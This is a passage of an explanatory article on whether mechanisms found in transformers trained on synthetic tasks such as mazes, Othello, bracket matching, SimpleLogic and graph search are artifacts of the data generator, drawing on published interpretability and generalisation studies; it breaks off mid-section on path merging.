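# Are the mechanisms found in transformers trained on synthetic tasks artifacts of the data generator?

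## Synthetic tasks, data generators and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. In addition to a network's answers, researchers study the numbers inside it and how one set of numbers produces the next. Much of their most detailed work is on small networks they trained themselves on artificial problems, such as finding a way through a maze, continuing a game of Othello, adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, or finding a route through a graph. A computer program generates the problems, often by the million, along with the right answers. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

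An orderly procedure that researchers find inside a transformer trained on a synthetic task may solve problems of that kind from any source, or it may work only on the sort of problems the data generator produced.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a chatbot, and it can be a square on a board, a maze coordinate or a number in an artificial task. The model first looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Tokens are only labels, so the input doesn't show which squares on a board are neighbours, and the model has to learn any such relation during training.

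Each position in the sequence now has a vector of its own, and the rest of the model keeps updating it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A model is a stack of layers, and a standard layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this at each position:

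stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP takes its input from the residual stream after the attention heads have added their outputs. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position, and a "key" vector and a "value" vector for every position it can draw on. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In models that generate text, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier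 ones (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the token with the highest score.

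All these matrices start as random numbers. For each batch of examples, training compares the model's scores with the correct tokens and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes a maze-solving or game-playing procedure into the model. A number called the seed sets the starting values, the order of the data, or both, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can end with different matrices.

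### How researchers look inside

A mechanism is the computation by which a model turns an input into an output, described as an algorithm. A circuit is the set of components (attention heads, neurons and the connections between them) that researchers say carries out that computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph. In this definition, the whole model is a network of parts that pass information to one another, and a circuit is the portion of the network that produces a particular behaviour. To find circuits, researchers work with the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for a given input.

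The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes on a model of the board game Othello to read whether each square was empty, black or white. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model's later layers use it. A flexible enough probe may also compute the property itself from cruder information in the activations, so Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random, untrained weights for comparison.

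An intervention goes further by changing the activations partway through the computation and observing the output. In the Othello case, the researchers took an unfinished game, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed from white to black, and then ran the rest of the computation. If the model uses the board information, its predicted moves should now fit the altered board and not the real one. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a chosen component's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the score of the right answer changes.

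An intervention can show that a component affects the output on the inputs tested, but not that the component is the whole mechanism, since other parts may do the same job in parallel. Researchers therefore test whether the behaviour breaks when they disable a proposed circuit and whether it survives when they disable everything else. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit rarely passes both tests while staying small, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

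Another limit of probes is that the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty that grows when many entries are active at once, in the hope that each entry still active corresponds to one recognisable concept. The method can produce candidate features that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot show that the model computes with them. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that dictionary entries can rebuild the activations well and be interpretable to people without being natural units for the network. Dictionaries also vary with the random seed, and according to the survey, two trained on the same data from different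 seeds often share fewer than half their features.

### Rules and generators

A procedurally generated task consists of a rule and a generator, which are easy to confuse. The rule determines the correct answer to every problem of a certain kind. The generator is the program that samples the training examples, and it induces a probability distribution over problems.

If a teacher sets addition exercises by throwing two dice, the exercises cover only the pairs from 1 + 1 to 6 + 6, although the rule of addition applies to every pair of numbers. A pupil who can add will get full marks, and so will a pupil who has memorised a table with 36 entries, so no exercise the dice produce can distinguish them. If the dice were loaded, every pair could still turn up, but some so rarely that a pupil could ignore them and lose almost no marks.

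The problem space is the full set of problems that the rule covers, including those the generator rarely or never produces. Coverage is the part of that space the generator produces, and how often it produces each problem. The dice have poor coverage of addition. In the tasks researchers use, coverage depends on choices that can look like technical details.

### Four families of task

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) studies models that receive a maze as text. The input lists, in shuffled order, which neighbouring cells of a square grid connect, followed by a starting cell and a target cell. The model must produce the shortest path between them, one coordinate at a time. The generator sets the grid size, the two endpoints and, most importantly, the procedure that lays out the passages. Randomised depth-first search connects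 all the cells without loops, so exactly one route joins any two of them. A variant called percolation then opens extra connections at random, each with probability 0.1 in these experiments, which makes loops possible. "Forkless" mazes connect each cell to at most two others. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that generates these mazes, which also lets the user limit the number of forks or discard mazes whose solution is too short.

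Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained their model to predict the next move from the earlier moves in a game, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The model never received the board or the rules, and training did not reward winning.

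Here the generator determines which games the model is trained on. One training set held championship games between human experts, taken from two online archives with a combined total of about 140,000 games. The other held 20 million synthetic games played without strategy. Li and colleagues describe these both as "legal but otherwise random moves" and as complete games sampled uniformly from the tree of all possible games. Strictly speaking, those are two different generators, because picking a random legal move at every turn favors games that pass through positions with few legal moves, whereas uniform sampling makes every complete game equally likely.

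Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as clock hours do after twelve. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113 as that number, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model receives two numbers followed by an equals sign and predicts the result. Of the four families, only this one has few enough possible problems (113 × 113 = 12,769) to check them all. The generator mainly determines which problems go into the training set (30% in the principal experiment), and the researchers could test the model on all the rest.

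The graph search task in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) uses directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The input gives the links in random order together with a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the model predicts the next vertex on a path from start to goal. The same problem can be written as a proof, where each link becomes a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and the model must find the next step towards a given conclusion.

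A graph problem's difficulty depends on its lookahead, the number of steps a model must search before it can choose the correct next vertex. Lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other path from the start that shares no vertex with it after the start, whichever is shorter. The search can stop when it reaches the goal or has exhausted every other path. The generator determines the structure of the graphs and therefore their lookahead. The experiments compare three generators. A "naïve" generator places the vertices in a row and draws random links from left to right. A "star" generator runs several chains outwards from the start and puts the goal at the end of one. A "balanced" generator builds graphs with a chosen lookahead and is designed to make simple rules of thumb useless.

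### Why researchers work this way

The most obvious advantage of synthetic tasks is that researchers know the true answer, and often the intermediate facts as well. For example, a short program can compute the Othello board after any sequence of moves, which gives researchers perfect labels for training probes. No comparable program exists for most of what a language model might represent when processing a newspaper article.

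A generator can also supply almost unlimited data. In the graph search experiments, models were trained on fresh examples throughout, 883 million in one comparison, after any that matched the test set were removed. If a model still fails, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason. In Othello, the large supply also helps rule out memorisation, because there are far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

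Models trained on synthetic tasks can also be small. The principal modular addition model has one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, few enough to examine one by one, whereas GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues started from the simplest possible transformers for this reason, intending to work upwards. Gupta and colleagues observe that the field has had great success in reverse-engineering small models on simple tasks, and that researchers have found circuits for clearly defined subtasks in larger models. But they add that knowing the right answer to every maze does not reveal the true circuit, and that without known circuits it is hard to check whether the methods for finding them work.

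Finally, a generator lets a researcher change one property of the data, keep the rest fixed and train again, which is nearly impossible with text from the internet. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) gives this precise control as a reason for the growing use of synthetic data, but also objects that many such datasets are flat sequences and lack the nested structure of language.

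The same control over the data raises the worry that the mechanisms are artifacts. Because one program generates all the training data, the model can use any regularity in that program's output, intended or not, to get answers right. In forkless mazes, for example, the path never branches after the first step out of the starting cell, so a model can complete it by following the corridor. Training on these mazes would not penalise a model for having no way to choose at a fork.

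A model can score well on test problems even if its mechanism is an artifact of the data generator, because researchers usually draw the test problems from the same generator. Checks on a circuit can have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues explain that in much of this work, researchers consider a circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset of queries. In a synthetic task, those queries would naturally come from the generator.

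Researchers who build these tasks know that models can learn shortcuts from the training data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* warns that the training distribution "must be carefully constructed" to keep shortcuts from being useful, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in its title. But careful construction can remove only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A researcher who has found a circuit, and has a high score on problems from the training generator, still cannot tell which of the generator's regularities the circuit needs.

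## What makes a mechanism an artifact of its generator

Let X be the problem space, and let f(x) be the answer that the task's rule gives to a problem x. The generator induces a distribution D, where D(x) is the probability that the next training example is x. A trained model computes some function g, and its error under the generator is

error(g, D) = the probability that g(x) differs from f(x) when x comes from D

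Training minimises a smooth substitute for this number, and an ordinary test score estimates it using new examples from the same generator. Neither depends on problems where D(x) = 0. If g and f agree on every problem where D(x) > 0, both have zero error, and no amount of data from D can distinguish them.

A model is a general solution over X if g(x) = f(x) for every x in X. Its mechanism is an artifact of the generator if it gives right answers under D only because of some regularity or limit of D, and gives wrong answers elsewhere in X. A single component can also be an artifact within an otherwise general mechanism. Both definitions require X to be specified. For example, a model that correctly adds any two three-digit numbers is a general solution for three-digit addition, but it may fail on four-digit numbers.

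A generator that can produce every problem in X may still produce some of them too rarely to affect what a model learns. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) calculate how severe this can be. Suppose pairs of 50-digit binary numbers are drawn uniformly, so that every pair is possible. The rules "left is at least as large as right" and "left is larger than right" disagree only on ties. A tie has probability 2^(−50), so a learner would need about 10^15 examples to expect to see one. More generally, suppose two candidate rules disagree with probability ε under D and the training set has fewer than 1/(2ε) examples. Then any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the correct rule when it is one particular rule of the two, and possibly when it is either.

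### A generator of six-bracket strings

A string of brackets is balanced if the brackets pair up, with each opening bracket before its closing partner. We can take X to be the 64 strings of six brackets, of which only five are balanced: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`.

Suppose that half the time the generator outputs one of these five strings, and otherwise it flips a single bracket in one of them to make a negative example. Every balanced string has three opening and three closing brackets, while every flipped string has four of one and two of the other. So a model that only counts brackets and answers "balanced" when there are three of each scores 100% in training and on any test set from the same generator.

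Of the 64 possible strings of six parentheses, 20 have three opening and three closing parentheses, but only five of those are balanced. Checking only that the two counts match therefore gives the wrong answer on the other 15, such as `)()()(` and `())(()`.

The counting rule's accuracy depends on the test set. It scores 49/64, or 77%, on all 64 strings weighted equally, but only 50% on a set where half the strings are balanced and the other half are made by swapping two brackets until the nesting breaks, because swapping brackets never changes the count.

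The flips can produce 18 different unbalanced strings, so with the 5 balanced ones this generator covers 23 of the 64. A model can label the other 41 either way without affecting the training loss, so 2^41 (about 2.2 trillion) classifications of X fit the training data perfectly. These include both the correct rule and counting. Which one the model learns therefore depends on other influences on training, such as the architecture or the starting weights.

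A researcher who analyzed the counting model might find a neat circuit and confirm every piece of it with interventions. The circuit would correctly explain how the model gets its answers, but it would be wrong to call it a circuit for balancing brackets.

Small choices in the generator's code decide whether this can happen. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a generator that corrupts balanced bracket strings by flipping some brackets and swapping others. The swaps produce strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broken nesting, so a model that only counted brackets would misclassify them.

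### Four kinds of dependence

A mechanism can depend on its generator through a shortcut, missing coverage, an algorithm sized to the training range, or a training target that already contains the generator's choices. These kinds of dependence overlap. In the bracket example, missing coverage makes the shortcut perfect. But they are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

A shortcut relies on a feature, often position, that correlates with the answer under one generator but isn't implied by the task. Suppose a model must copy whatever followed an earlier trigger token. If the generator always places the trigger at the same distance, the model can copy from a fixed position without locating the trigger. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) relates the variety of distances to whether the model learns this shortcut or a mechanism that locates the trigger.

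Shortcuts can also follow exactly from the way a generator builds its sequences, and such shortcuts are hard to foresee. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of numbers from 0 to 63. At some positions, the generator replaced the next number with the sum of the previous K numbers, modulo 64. This was meant to make a model combine K earlier numbers, so that raising K would make the task harder in a controlled way.

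Take K = 3 and the numbers 5, 9, 2. The next number is 16, and if the position after that is also a sum, it holds 9 + 2 + 16 = 27. There is another way to get 27: double the last number and subtract the one four places back, 2 × 16 − 5. Subtracting one sum from the next shows that this always works when two sums are adjacent:

s(t) = 2·s(t−1) − s(t−K−1)

The formula needs two earlier numbers, regardless of K. It gives wrong answers when the preceding position is not itself a sum, but every position in the sequences used for Dong's main test was a sum.

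Training times pointed to the shortcut because they did not keep rising with K. Models took a median of 300 steps to learn the task at K = 2 and 1,738 at K = 3, but 1,175, 938 and 962 at K = 4, 5 and 6. Dong then tested the models at positions where the shortcut fails and the true sum still holds. With K = 2, they kept 94% of their accuracy. With K = 3 and K = 4, accuracy fell to 6.0% and 1.5%, where guessing would give 1.6%. Dong withdrew the measurements for K ≥ 3 and based the main estimate on a different task, in which the model reports whether the number of ones among K randomly chosen bits is odd. Knowing only some of those bits gives no information about the answer, so a partial rule can't work. This case is more worrying than the bracket example because the training data included some positions where the shortcut fails. The models learned it anyway, apparently because it was easier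 to reach than the more accurate solution.

Coverage can be missing, as in the forkless mazes, even when the data contain no misleading feature. The remedy is to add the missing problems, but a shortcut may persist however many problems are added if none of them contradicts it.

An algorithm sized to the training range has the right steps, but only as many as the generator's problems required. If no training problem needs more than six steps of reasoning, training doesn't reward a seventh. In graph search, the range is the lookahead. This limit is easy to confuse with a limit of the architecture, since a transformer that answers immediately has only as many successive steps as it has layers. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) tested models on deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Models that wrote out their reasoning stayed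 near-perfect on formulas from unfamiliar distributions, but the paper claims a general procedure only for formulas with as many variables as those in training.

Training on short problems does not always produce an algorithm that works only on short problems, however. In one experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learned to follow chains from examples that required at most four steps. It then solved every test problem, including those that required up to eleven steps, by moving along the chain one link at a time. The chains had length 12 in both training and testing, so the harder test problems required more steps but not longer inputs.

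In the last kind of dependence, unlike the others, the model may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. When several answers are correct, the generator picks one for the training example, and the model also learns the pattern in these choices. In program synthesis, for example, a model must write a program that maps given inputs to given outputs. The programs x + sin(x) and sin(x) + x are equally good, but the training loss compares the model's text, character by character, with the version the generator chose. In Othello, a model trained on expert games learns which legal moves experts favour as well as which moves are legal. In such cases f itself changes with the generator. A model whose predictions fit one generator worse than another has not necessarily taken a shortcut, since the right answer may have changed.

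### Seeds and architecture

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested a full-size version of the bracket example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They generated a million training strings of up to 40 brackets. Half were balanced, half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and none had equal numbers but broken nesting. They trained 270 small transformers on these strings, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the starting weights and the order of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same generator.

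Then they tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal counts and broken nesting. Most models either rejected nearly all these strings, as the nesting rule requires, or accepted nearly all of them, as counting does. A small third group judged by the first bracket alone, though only on the unfamiliar strings. None of the one-layer models learned nesting. Models with two or three layers learned either nesting or counting, depending on the settings and the seed.

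So the generator made the artifact possible, and architecture and seed determined which models had it. If a researcher trains one model on each of two generators and finds two different mechanisms, the difference could come from the seeds. To attribute it to the generators, the researcher needs several runs on each, and the difference between the two groups of runs must be large compared with the variation within each group.

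A generator can also influence which rule a model learns without ruling out either one. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 models on the same kind of bracket data and found a mixture of the two rules, with an average accuracy of 31% on the strings where the rules disagree. They then added strings that are balanced except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so the training loss still did not distinguish the rules, yet all 100 new models learned to count, and average accuracy on the strings where the rules disagree fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with nearly equal counts instead raised the average from 31% to 50%.

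Wang and Murfet explain this by how tightly the data constrain each solution. Among solutions with equal loss, their theory favours the one whose weights can vary more without raising the loss. The first set of added strings reduced that freedom for nesting and left it almost unchanged for counting. They meant the second set to reduce the freedom for counting, but it increased the freedom for nesting instead. Whatever the exact cause, knowing which functions fit the data is not enough to predict which one a model will learn.

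### SimpleLogic

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately left a known gap in their data. A generator that covers the whole problem space is a harder case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined one in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using BERT, an early transformer language model, and a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic.

A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts ("Alice is tender"), rules ("If tender, then homely") and a query ("Alice is homely?"). The model must predict whether the query follows from the facts and rules. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a set of 150, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowing their English meanings doesn't help.

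Forward chaining solves every problem. It starts from the facts, applies any rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. For a true query, the problem's reasoning depth is the number of rounds the shortest proof needs. For a false query, the depth is based on how far the search must go before it fails. Depths run from 0 to 6.

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can represent this procedure by setting its weights by hand. The first layer turns the text into a vector for each rule, with slots for its conditions and its conclusion. In every later layer, attention heads compare each condition with the conclusions of the other rules and copy over the truth value of any match. The MLP then marks a rule's conclusion as true if all its conditions are true. Each of these later layers performs one round of forward chaining. A model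 built this way with n layers solves any problem of depth up to n − 2, so the standard 12-layer BERT can solve problems up to depth 10. The hand-built model scored 100%.

The proof shows that the architecture can solve the task, so a model's failure cannot be blamed on the architecture. It does not show that training will find these weights. Further training on examples can even destroy an exact solution already in place, according to a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the SimpleLogic researchers, which György and colleagues cite.

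Drawing uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems would be useless, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two other methods. Rule-priority sampling chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling first marks each adjective as true or false at random, and then samples facts and rules consistent with those marks. Each method can produce every problem in the space, and each supplied 560,000 examples, with equal numbers at every depth.

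Accuracy, in per cent, by reasoning depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
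| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on rule-priority data gets 95.5% of the deepest problems right on its own test set, but only 57.3% on label-priority problems of the same depth, which is not much better than chance. When a model trained on label-priority data is tested on rule-priority problems, its accuracy collapses earlier, at depth 1.

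One possible remedy is to train on both kinds of data, and the resulting model did well on both. But its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the label-priority sampler so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

Their explanation starts with the number of rules. In this kind of logic, adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so queries are more likely to be true in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of queries are true when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% when there are 80. Because this tendency comes from the logic rather than a flaw in one program, it should appear under nearly any sampler not designed to cancel it. The researchers found it in rule-priority, label-priority and uniform data. Its strength and shape vary between samplers, so a model that has fitted its predictions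 to one sampler's version will predict badly on another's.

To check that BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data in which the number of rules (up to 80) no longer predicted the answer. At depth 6, the original model scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, down from 95.5% on the unbalanced ones. A model trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. They conclude that the original model's drop can only come from its use of rule count, which is slightly too strong because the balancing must also have weakened any other feature that varies with the number of rules. The improvement on label-priority problems also closes only about 11 points of the 38-point gap between the original model's rule-priority and label-priority scores, so most of the failure has other causes.

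Removing the other correlations as well soon becomes impractical. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule are also cues. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are true. This rises to 97.5% among those whose average rule length falls within a narrow band, and to 99.1% among those that also have exactly 58 rules. Balancing just that last group would require generating at least 56 times as much data and discarding most of it. Four years later, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a method that greatly weakens such correlations, both for simple counts and for features of a problem's graph structure, but notes that models may still find more complicated ones.

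### Replications and replies

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and got the same pattern. Their BERT, trained on rule-priority data, scored 95.9% at depth 6 on its own test set and 50.0% on label-priority problems. They also trained a model to write out a whole proof in one go, but it did no better overall. When trained on rule-priority data, it averaged 84.5% on rule-priority problems and 75.2% on label-priority problems.

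The approach that worked had the network suggest one rule at a time, while a conventional program checked the suggestion, applied the rule and presented the updated problem. All versions of this hybrid scored above 99.8% on every test set, whichever sampler had supplied the training data. This is probably because the number of rules in a problem predicts the final answer fairly well but doesn't help predict which rule to apply next. The shortcut was still in the data, but it didn't help the model with the new training target. The checking program also helped by keeping track of what the network had already proved.

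György and colleagues got a similar result without an external checker. They trained a transformer on rule-priority problems with the forward-chaining steps written out, and it scored 100% on rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones. The SimpleLogic failure is therefore specific to models trained on question-and-answer pairs to answer in a single pass, and is not a general limit on transformers.

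*Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) also reports that a model fine-tuned on SimpleLogic did not improve on other logic datasets. This result is weaker evidence about artifacts because those datasets differ from SimpleLogic in language and logical scope, so they are outside the original problem space.

### What a change of generator proves

Failing one of these tests is more conclusive than passing it. Let D′ be a second distribution over the same X. If g makes errors under D′, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for some x in X, so g is not a general solution over X. This holds for any D′, however contrived, provided that its problems belong to X and the rule has not changed. A test that also introduces unfamiliar symbols or longer inputs evaluates g over a larger space than X.

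Almost every trained network would fail this standard if it were applied literally, though. BERT scored 95.5% at depth 6 on its own test set, so it is not an exact solution even there. Comparing error rates across samplers is more informative. A model that ran the right procedure with occasional errors should make them about equally often on problems of equal depth, whichever sampler the problems came from. BERT's error rate at depth 6 rose from 4.5% to 42.7% when the sampler changed, which is hard to explain as occasional errors.

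Identifying which kind of dependence caused such a drop takes a more specific test, such as Dong's test at positions where the shortcut and the true sum give different answers, or the balanced version of SimpleLogic.

Stable accuracy establishes little by itself. The model trained on both SimpleLogic samplers passed two different tests and failed the third. Even a perfect score on 1,000 problems from D′ shows only that the error rate under D′ is probably below about 0.3%, and it puts no limit on the error rate under another distribution. Passing a test is stronger evidence when the new problems remove the cues a shortcut would need. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* includes pairs of formulas that differ in a single token, one with a solution and one without, so overall statistics are nearly useless for telling them apart. Near-perfect accuracy on these pairs is good evidence for a real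 procedure, though not proof.

Accuracy can also be stable and low. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, listed about seven million arithmetic programs with up to six operations. A model received 1,000 input–output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them. The researchers drew training sets of a million programs in three ways: evenly over program structure, evenly over program behaviour, or evenly from groups of programs that compute the same function, which gave variety in both structure and behaviour. All three samplers could produce the whole range of programs.

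Share of problems solved at the first attempt, in per cent:

| Training set | Tested on varied structure | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on variety in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied structure | 18.4 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Varied behaviour | 10.6 | 30.5 | 9.9 |
| Variety in both | 19.5 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

The model trained on varied behaviour looks by far the best when tested only on problems from its own sampler, but it loses two thirds of its score on the other two test sets. The model trained on both kinds of variety scores about the same on all three, which suggests that the test sets are about equally hard. It still fails about four problems in five on each set, so it is robust to a change of sampler but has not learned anything close to a general solution.

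Voigt and colleagues also held back whole regions of the space from training. The score did not fall for programs whose behaviour lay outside the training region (13.1% in both cases). For programs with unfamiliar structure, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of 30%, and larger models did not close the gap. Programs with unusual structures may be harder to find, which would explain part of the drop. Still, "outside the training data" is too vague a description to be useful, because the same model can cope with one kind of novelty and fail with another.

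All of these tests concern the function g, so claims about circuits need their own tests under the new generator. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced every attention pattern in their bracket models with a uniform one, accuracy on strings from the training generator fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the disputed strings changed substantially and sometimes improved. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested these models only on strings from the training generator would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

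### Is any solution general apart from a distribution?

One could object to the distinction on the grounds that every solution is fitted to some distribution. Learning theory normally measures a model's performance relative to a distribution, and no learner does well on all of them. On this view, "artifact" is only a new name for the familiar fact that models do best on data like their training data.

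For tasks with a rule, we can ask whether a mechanism is correct on every problem, which doesn't depend on the distribution. György and colleagues point out that a model's worst error over all distributions on X equals its worst error on any single problem, because one possible distribution puts all its weight on that problem. A model with no errors on X therefore has no errors under any distribution on X. The hand-built BERT is correct on every SimpleLogic problem. The bracket-counting rule gets 15 strings wrong, and they are the same strings whatever the generator.

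The objection is right about degrees of generality. Counting is 77% correct if all 64 strings have equal weight, but that figure changes with the weights. Since trained models are rarely exact, most claims that one is "more general" than another depend on the test distribution, which researchers should state. The objection also holds where no rule fixes the answer independently of the data, as in speech recognition or predicting an expert's next move.

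Whether a learner reaches an exact solution depends heavily on the examples it gets, and more coverage is not always the deciding factor. György and colleagues prove that for any linear yes-or-no rule on d binary variables, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which a standard maximum-margin classifier learns to get all 2^d possible inputs right. With 100 variables, that is at most 202 examples for about 10^30 possible inputs. They expect a neural network trained on the same examples to do very poorly.

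## Graph search: how the choice of graphs decides the algorithm

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trains the same small transformer separately on graphs from three generators and tests each model on the graphs of the other two. Each model has to predict the next vertex on a path from start to goal.

### Lookahead and the three generators

A small graph shows how to count lookahead, the number of steps a model must search before choosing:

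```
          ┌→ 2 → 3 → 4  (goal)
(start) 1 ┤
          └→ 5 → 6
```

The path to the goal has three steps and the other route has two, so the lookahead is 2. A two-step search finds that vertex 5 leads only to a dead end, so vertex 2 must be the right choice, even though the search hasn't reached vertex 4. A link from 6 to a new vertex 7 would raise the lookahead to 3. Adding more vertices after 7 wouldn't raise it further, because a three-step search reaches the goal.

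The naïve generator places between 3 and 41 vertices in a row and draws each vertex's parents (the vertices with links into it) uniformly from those to its left. A vertex gets one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. The generator then shuffles the labels and picks a random start and goal, trying again if no path joins them. It can produce every directed acyclic graph that fits the input and has at most four parents per vertex, so its coverage looks complete.

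But parents drawn this way keep routes short. If every vertex had one parent, the last of 41 vertices would be 4.3 steps from the first on average, and extra parents can only bring it closer. A long lookahead also needs two long routes that leave the same start and stay separate. Most naïve problems therefore have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. The researchers call lookaheads above 6 possible but "astronomically unlikely" for graphs with 41 vertices.

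For a chosen lookahead L, the balanced generator builds a chain of L links from start to goal and one or more other chains of L or L + 1 links from the same start. A model could still exploit this regular shape, because the start would be the only vertex without a parent and every other vertex would have exactly one. So the generator also adds a chain leading into the start, then extra vertices with up to three parents and three children each, which it tends to attach to vertices that already have many links. Every lookahead up to 20 appears equally often in training. Twenty is the maximum for 41 vertices, because two chains of 20 links from a shared start use all of them.

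The star generator, which also varies the number and length of its chains, makes no attempt to remove such cues.

Each model had six layers with one attention head per layer and, unlike the models behind chatbots, could use later positions in the input as well as earlier ones. The model trained on naïve graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, even at 5, which occurred in its training data. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naïve ones. This may be partly because no vertex in a star graph has two parents, while about three in eight vertices in a naïve graph do. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph.

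These results come from one model per generator, and the random seed matters a lot in this task. In a separate experiment with eight-layer models, the researchers trained 14 seeds for each maximum graph size, using 236 million balanced examples per run. The share of seeds that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution, the threshold for success, fell towards zero as the graphs grew. So a model may fail to learn to search even with the right generator, and a single failed run is weak evidence against a generator. Still, the naïve model's errors are hard to attribute to an unlucky seed alone, because they increased where its training examples became scarce.

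### Path merging

In the models that learned to search, the researchers found evidence of an algorithm they call path merging. At each vertex's position, the model stores a set of other vertices, either those that the vertex can reach or those that can reach it. In each layer, attention copies in the set stored at a vertex on the boundary of the current set, and the model keeps the union of the two.

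Take a path of eight steps from vertex 0 to vertex 8, and suppose the model works backwards from the goal. The set at vertex 8 can then grow as follows:

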